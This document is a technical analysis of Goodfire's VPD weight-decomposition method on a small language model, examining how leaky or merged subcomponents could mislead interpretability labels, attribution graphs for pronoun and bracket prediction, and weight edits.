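For scale, Goodfire reports in the online version of the paper that setting all of the target model's weight matrices to zero produces a divergence of about 67.2. A model that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8. After 160 steps, the decomposed model does far worse than this uniform guess, even though the optimiser can only weaken subcomponents that are supposed to be partly or wholly unneeded.

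Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be undesirable because it would rule out valid decompositions of networks with interference. They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the ablations a researcher might realistically perform. They don't know how much that is, and they suspect a decomposition could be substantially more robust than this one.

Interference probably doesn't account for all the damage. At the end of training, the masks that carried over between batches gave a divergence of 0.57, compared with 0.24 for random masks. The optimiser had only a few steps to adapt them to each new batch, so some of the faults it exploited must have been present in many texts. A stronger test would apply masks found on one batch, unchanged, to another. If the divergence stayed high, the decomposition would have systematic faults.

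Even then, the faults might not be leaks. The optimiser could also do damage if the importance function gave a needed subcomponent too low a value, or if the remainder contained useful weights. The test also misses full merges, because adversarial masks, like random ones, leave a merged subcomponent intact whenever its importance is 1.

Subcomponents that are nearly always needed are the hardest to check this way. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix, which helps determine where each position gets information from, is important on 96.7% of tokens. The optimiser can almost never remove it, so it could contain several functions without affecting the result.

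Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a control decomposition with only random masks and otherwise identical settings. They report that without adversarial training, an optimiser can find masks that make the output worse than random. The full method has the same weakness after enough steps, so the two differ only in degree.

Adversarial training helped most when the two decompositions were compared at small values of r, where the unneeded subcomponents are almost off. Random masks rarely cover this case, because the average of thousands of independent draws is nearly always close to one half. The comparison is less informative about cancelling leaks, because if every subcomponent has the same r, positive and negative leaks still cancel at any value.

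### What the unneeded subcomponents still contribute

A less aggressive check is to choose masks by a fixed rule and measure how well the model predicts text. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. Bushnaq and colleagues also converted each loss into the share of its training compute that the target model had used when it reached the same loss. All these results leave out the remainder.

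| Masks | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importances above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importances above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Subcomponents with an importance of 0 are supposed to be dispensable, but removing all of them raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94. Random masks, which keep these subcomponents at about half strength on average, close about half of that gap. The subcomponents therefore seem to do some useful computation together, though most contribute too little to count as needed individually. This would be spreading, and also leakage wherever those subcomponents have functions of their own. Mistakes by the importance function could also produce a similar gap.

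VPD trains on random masks, not on masks set directly from the importances, so the losses measured with the importance masks are more trustworthy. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training on the importance masks could make this loss almost perfect, but they warn that this would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the target's computation.

These losses don't detect full merges, and they don't detect leaks that cancel when all the unneeded subcomponents are off together. They are also averages over all tokens, so even a large leak hardly changes them if it affects a rarely used function.

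### Whether a subcomponent's inputs belong together

Merging should be easier to notice in the text. If a subcomponent has one function, the passages where it is important should have something in common. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with intruder detection. They gave a language model several passages that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. A random guess is right 20% of the time, which corresponds to four activating passages and one intruder.

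They ran the same test on transcoders, a dictionary method that replaces an MLP layer with a wider and sparser one. When they counted every importance above 0 as activity, VPD's subcomponents scored much lower than when they ignored importances below 0.1. With the 0.1 threshold, the subcomponents were about as coherent as the units of transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations, and more coherent than the units of transcoders trained, like VPD, on the final output.

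A good score is weaker evidence against merging than it may seem. Suppose a subcomponent is important on French text half the time and on computer code the other half, and the intruder is about sport. The four genuine passages can divide in three ways:

| Genuine passages | Probability | A perfect judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| All of one kind | 12.5% | always |
| Two of each kind | 37.5% | always |
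| Three of one kind and one of the other | 50% | half the time |

The merged subcomponent would score 75%. If only 10% of its passages were code, it would score about 85%. A clean subcomponent with a less obvious theme could easily score lower.

The test can miss partial leakage. If a subcomponent holds some weights for French but has an importance of 0 on French text, its examples will include no French passages. The test can also give a false positive, because a network might use one mechanism for two kinds of text that look unrelated to the judge.

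### Whether the threshold removes noise

Bushnaq and colleagues justify ignoring importances below 0.1 on the grounds that this raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. If subcomponents mattered much to the output where their importance is this low, removing them there should raise the loss more. Some of the small values are probably errors by the importance function, which has to predict 38,912 numbers at every position.

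But the loss is an average, and secondary roles may be rare. If a role occurs once in 1,000 tokens and the loss rises by 1 each time it is missing, the average rises by only 0.001. Ten such roles could disappear while the change in loss stays below the threshold, and they could account for all of that change.

The importance penalty is another reason for caution. VPD raises each importance to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so by the end it penalizes an importance of 0.05 about 30% as much as an importance of 1. This strongly pushes small importances that do nothing toward zero, so those that remain may have some use.

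The improvement in the intruder scores fits both explanations, because random errors and a weak second function would each make a subcomponent's passages less coherent. Researchers could tell the two apart by running intruder detection only on passages where the importance is between 0 and 0.1. If those passages have a theme of their own, the subcomponent probably has a secondary role. Removing the subcomponent on just those passages would then show how much that role matters. Until someone does this, the higher scores are good evidence that most subcomponents have a coherent main function, but not that it is their only function.

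### Adding subcomponents

Another check is to give VPD more subcomponents than it needs and see whether it uses them. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, from about 19,500 to 156,000. For this test, they counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. Every run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents and about the same sparsity and reconstruction. By contrast, the number of units that transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

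This is strong evidence against feature splitting, because a method that kept producing narrower units would have used the extra ones. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy models with a known answer and a small model trained on simple stories.

A flat count is not evidence against merging. If training favours one merged subcomponent over two separate ones, it will do so however many spare subcomponents there are, and the count will stay flat. The count would also stay flat if every subcomponent leaked by the same amount in every run. Even the smallest run had nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used, so the test doesn't show what happens when there are too few.

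The researchers also measured how many units in a small decomposition had more than one match in a decomposition eight times as large. Two units matched if the cosine similarity of their write vectors was above 0.5. In the small transcoder, 57% of units had more than one match, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. But VPD's write vectors were not very similar between runs in general. The low figure doesn't show that the larger run found the same subcomponents, because it would also be low if most subcomponents had no match.

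### Starting from a different seed

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained VPD from five random starting points and compared the results using mean max cosine similarity. Each subcomponent's score is its similarity to the closest subcomponent in another run.

| | Between trained runs | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |

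The similarity was well above chance but far from complete. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised it only to 0.32. Transcoders trained on the final output were slightly less consistent than VPD, with scores of 0.44 and 0.35 for the two types. Those trained to reproduce activations were much more consistent, at 0.81 and 0.61.

An average of 0.28 could mean that every subcomponent has a poor match, or that just over a quarter have a perfect match and the rest match only by chance. In the second case, researchers could trust the stable quarter more than the others, so the individual scores would be more useful than the average.

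Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these results. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms. One reason to expect this is that shared maps have no single correct division.

Low agreement between runs does not prove leakage. High agreement does not rule it out either, because every run minimises the same loss, and a merge that the loss favours could appear in all of them.

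Differences between runs could help to find merges. If one run merges two functions and another separates them, the merged subcomponent should be close to the sum of two subcomponents from the other run. For that sum to have rank one, the two must share either a write direction or a read direction. Comparing write vectors alone, as in the test for feature splitting, could pick out such a pair, but it would also pick out other subcomponents that write in similar directions. Researchers would have to compare both the read and write vectors, then remove the two subcomponents one at a time to check that they affect different text.

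## What mixed components do to labels, circuits and edits

Suppose one component holds all the weights for feature A and 0.3 of the weights for feature B, and a second component holds the remaining 0.7 of B. A occurs on 1% of inputs and B on 10%, and the two never occur together. The mixture can cause a mistake when a researcher names the first component, when they use that name to explain how the network reaches an output, and when they delete the component to remove A.

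### Strong examples and typical examples

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 inputs, 100 contain A and 1,000 contain B. Each feature takes a random value between 0 and 1 when present, and the component's activation equals that value for A and 0.3 times that value for B. B alone can't push the activation above 0.3, but about 70 of the A inputs do. The 70 strongest examples therefore all contain A, and a researcher who reads only those will label the component "A".

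Counting the inputs on which the component matters gives a different impression. If removing it changes the output whenever either feature is present, it matters on 1,100 inputs, about 91% of which contain B.

Bushnaq and colleagues use activation and causal importance as evidence of what a subcomponent does. A 30% leak cuts the activation to 30%, but the importance can stay close to 1, as it did in the earlier SPD calculation. A therefore ranks higher by activation, but B has the higher count by importance because it is ten times as common.

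A gap between a component's activation and its importance doesn't prove that the component is mixed. For example, one query subcomponent in the second attention layer has a high activation on most copula verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remain". But it is important mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, and usually not after "he" or "they".

The reason lies in how attention works. A query represents what one position looks for, and a key represents what an earlier position offers. Bushnaq and colleagues write the attention score as a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, where each pair contributes

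(query's inner activation) × (match between write vectors) × (key's inner activation)

The match between query and key is a dot product that also depends on the distance between the two positions. The key subcomponents that best match this query respond to words like "it" and "there". In a text with only "he is", their inner activations are low, so the product is small and removing the query subcomponent changes little. The same mechanism would be labeled "copula verbs" based on activation, and something closer to "it is" and "there is" based on importance.

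### What an automatic label can miss

Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, write eight-word labels for the 10,000 most frequently needed subcomponents. For each subcomponent, they gave the model up to 30 random passages in which the importance exceeded 0.1, with the importance and activation marked. They told it to rely mainly on importance and to treat strong activations with low importance as background.

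For the mixed component, this procedure would probably lead to the opposite mistake. About 27 of the 30 passages would contain B, and there is a 6% chance that none would contain A. The label would probably be "B", although the component holds all of A and less than a third of B. If the importance function wrongly gave B inputs a value below 0.1, the sample would contain only A, and the label would leave out B.

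A subcomponent's rare functions are easy to miss even when the importances are right. If a function accounts for 1% of the inputs on which the subcomponent matters, 74% of random samples of 30 such inputs will contain no example of it.

Bushnaq and colleagues found several errors of this kind by reading examples themselves. Two query subcomponents respond mostly to the tokens just after the first token of a text, but their labels don't mention this. A subcomponent in the third MLP layer also seems important when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, which its label omits. These errors are weak evidence of leakage, because a label can also misdescribe a clean subcomponent.

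### How the wrong label enters an explanation

To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are subcomponents at particular positions in the text, and its edges estimate how much one node directly affects another. For an edge from node 1 to node 2,

attribution = s × a₁ × g₁

Here s is the rate at which node 2's activation changes with node 1's, a₁ is node 1's activation, and g₁ is node 1's importance. The researchers block the paths through all other subcomponents when they calculate s, so it excludes indirect effects.

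On an input with B at full strength, the mixed component has an activation of 0.3 and an importance near 1. If both components that hold B affect the output in the same way, the graph shows a node labelled "A" supplying 30% of B's effect. If A is women's names and B is scientific writing, a reader of the graph would conclude that the model uses women's names to predict scientific terms, and might look for a bias that the network doesn't have.

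If the importance function wrongly gave the component a value of 0 on this input, the node would disappear from the graph. The explanation would then cover only 70% of B's weights, and the graph would not show that the rest were missing.

In the VPD decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in the first MLP layer that is active on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, "perhaps particularly scientific ones". It appears in their graph for predicting a gendered pronoun, where the connection with women makes sense. They don't examine it in a graph for scientific text, so the risk of misreading such a graph is an inference.

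### The pronoun graph

The pronoun graph explains why the model predicts "her" (probability 0.586) after "The princess lost". A typical prompt activates hundreds of subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the graph. They kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the lowest importances that kept "her" likely. Only subcomponents that already had an importance above 0 on this prompt could remain.

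They did this in two ways. In the main version, "her" had to stay likely under both random and adversarial masks. In the other version, they used the importances directly as masks, which removes all the unneeded subcomponents together. The first search kept 150 subcomponents and the second kept six. The table gives the probability of "her" for each graph:

| Masks used in the test | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
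|---|---|---|
| Importances as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways. Four, in the first MLP layer and the fourth attention layer, carry the subject's female gender from "princess" to "lost". The other two, in the third MLP layer, detect the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely. The same two pathways are among the strongest in the 150-subcomponent graph. Removing the last subcomponent of the first pathway from the target model changes the model's top prediction to "his".

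The small graph is easy to read, but it predicts "her" more confidently than the target model does. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that its six subcomponents can promote "her" but can't suppress pathways that promote other words. They consider the larger graph more faithful, though still incomplete.

Pruning can also hide a mixed component, so a small, readable graph is poor evidence that its components are clean. In the running example, 0.7 of B may be enough to make the right token very likely. A search that uses importances as masks could then drop the node labelled "A" and leave a graph in which only the component labelled "B" contributes. Adversarial masks make this less likely but can't prevent it if 0.7 of B is enough.

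Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with "The prince lost", which the model continues with "his". The larger graph had 160 subcomponents. It shared 95 of them with the princess graph at the same positions, but lacked those that carry the information that the subject is female. The small graph again had six. When the model ran on the princess prompt with only these six, it predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns.

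### The bracket graph

In the second case study, the model reads `< u , v` and predicts a closing `>` with probability 0.547. The adversarially pruned graph has 158 subcomponents, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks.

Bushnaq and colleagues removed the two subcomponents with the largest attributions to `>` from the target model. The probability of `>` fell to 0.158 without one, 0.243 without the other, and 0.046 without both. Much of the lost probability went to other delimiters, such as a closing parenthesis. This supports the labels more strongly than examples alone would, because the output changed as one would expect if the labels were right.

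Another ablation shows how much the choice of masks matters. Removing the second attention layer's output subcomponents at `v` from the target model lowered the probability of `>` to 0.015. Removing them from the graph gave a similar probability, 0.021, under adversarial masks, but with importances as masks the probability stayed at about 1.

Some nodes in this graph aren't specific to closing brackets. One output subcomponent in the third attention layer is active inside angled brackets and also on what appear to be chat messages, especially at line breaks. This could be leakage, or the network may use one mechanism for both, since chat logs often put user names in angled brackets. Removing the subcomponent on each kind of text would show whether it matters for both, but not whether the network has separate weights for them.

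Edge sizes are also approximate. When attention is almost entirely on one position, small changes barely affect it, so gradients can underestimate the effect of a full ablation. An attribution graph can therefore understate a leak.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single prompts into an account of bracket closing or pronoun prediction, and eventually of the whole model. Suppose the components in set S₁ explain the output on input x₁, and those in S₂ explain it on x₂. If unneeded components really can be left on or off in any combination, then

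f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

where f(x | S) is the network's output on x with only the components in S switched on. The extra components from S₂ aren't needed on x₁, so leaving them on should change nothing. The same holds for x₂, which means that the combined set works for both inputs.

Whether this works for the mixed component depends on its importance. Suppose its importance on a B input is wrongly 0. The explanation of that input then contains only the other component and produces 0.7 of B's effect. Combining it with the explanation of an A input changes the output, because this adds the mixed component and raises B's effect to 1. Training against ablations is meant to prevent this error.

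If the mixed component has an importance of 1 on both inputs, it belongs to both explanations. The combined set then gives the correct output for each input, even though the component is still mixed. A full merge of A and B would also give the correct outputs. Robustness to ablation therefore supports combining sets of weights, but it doesn't make their labels correct. The combined explanation would still include a node labelled "A" in its account of B.

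Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this purpose.

### Deleting A and losing part of B

Deleting the mixed component removes all of A and leaves B with 70% of its contribution. Out of 10,000 inputs, the deletion removes A on 100, as intended, and weakens B on 1,000. If every feature is at full strength and contributes 1 to some output, the squared changes add up to 100 for A and 1,000 × 0.3², or 90, for B, so the side effect on B makes up almost half of the total squared change.

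A test that checks only the model's top answer could miss this. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and B raises the score of the correct one by 2, which gives it a probability of 0.88. After the deletion, B raises the score by only 1.4 and the probability falls to 0.80, but the correct token still comes first.

Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a hypothetical edit that would erase some of a model's knowledge of biology by masking subcomponents that are important in biology contexts but not in others. If A were the biology, this rule would not mask the mixed component, because it is also important for B. The researcher would have to leave A in place or separate the two features first. The rule protects B only if the importance function marks the component as important for B.

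### Editing emoticons by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer's output matrix that were active on the first characters of emoticons and had little or no activation elsewhere, even when the same characters were used in other ways. They edited one subcomponent to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as `:o`.

They chose one of the six, kept its read vector v, and replaced its write vector u. The edited matrix is

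W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ

The new write vector is −αû, where û is a vector of length 1 in the direction that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. This subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons, so the two minus signs cancel and the score of "o" rises.

The edit had its intended effect. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the predictions of the edited and original models on the 20 tokens before and after each position where the subcomponent was important, and separately on tokens from the whole dataset where it wasn't important. They also trained LoRA adapters, small low-rank changes to the same matrix, to produce "o" while keeping other predictions unchanged.

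Near emoticons, the adapters trained on 10 examples had a better balance between the intended effect and side effects than the hand edit, but they did not across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, they had a better balance both near emoticons and across the dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and the example cherry-picked. They suggest that some of the side effects may come from the fourth layer, which processes the edited output before the final prediction. The results don't show how much leakage contributes to the side effects, if at all.

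These measures would also largely miss damage to a second function. If the subcomponent were important for something besides emoticons, the dataset-wide comparison would leave out the tokens where that function matters, and the comparison near emoticons would include few of them. Success was measured by the average probability of "o" wherever the subcomponent was active, so an unwanted "o" where the second function matters could count as a success.

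A Goodfire researcher later used the same decomposition to destroy the model's ability to predict German. The researcher chose a subcomponent in the fourth attention layer whose label mentioned only German, and trained only its multiplier, a single number. In the better solutions, the multiplier became negative. German predictions became no better than random guessing, while English, French and Spanish were almost unaffected. But Italian predictions also got worse, and the subcomponent's examples suggested that it wasn't purely German.

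In that experiment, a researcher relied on an incomplete label, and the edit damaged another ability. This doesn't prove leakage, because the network might process parts of German and Italian with the same weights. The 30% loss of B in the running example is a calculated figure, and neither editing experiment measured the loss from a known leak. The closest evidence comes from APD's toy network, where removing supposedly unrelated components sometimes caused large errors.

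### Checks before trusting a label

A researcher should read weak examples as well as strong ones. For the mixed component, activations between 0.2 and 0.3 come from about 10 A inputs and 333 B inputs, so a sample from this range would consist almost entirely of B inputs. The researcher should also sample positive and negative activations separately, because some subcomponents seem to have unrelated functions depending on the sign. The sign has no meaning by itself, since reversing both the read and write vectors leaves the matrix unchanged, so the researcher should check whether the two groups of examples have different themes.

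The next step is to remove the component on inputs that don't fit its label, which here are the 9,900 inputs without A. With B at full strength, the squared change is 0.09 on each B input but averages only 0.009 over all 9,900, so it is better to rank the inputs by how much the output changes and read those at the top. A researcher needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including a function that occurs once in 10,000. Repeating the test with random sets of other unneeded components also removed can expose leaks that would otherwise cancel.

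A researcher should also test the component alone. In a toy network, this can be done by switching off all the other components and presenting one feature at a time. The mixed component would produce all of A's effect and 0.3 of B's, while a full merge would produce all of both. In VPD's language model, one subcomponent can't produce sensible text by itself, so a researcher could instead keep the other matrices intact and leave only the chosen subcomponent in its own matrix, then compare the predictions with those made with all subcomponents removed from that matrix. The difference would show what the subcomponent can do without the others in its matrix. It wouldn't show that the others are unnecessary, as the six-subcomponent pronoun graph demonstrates.
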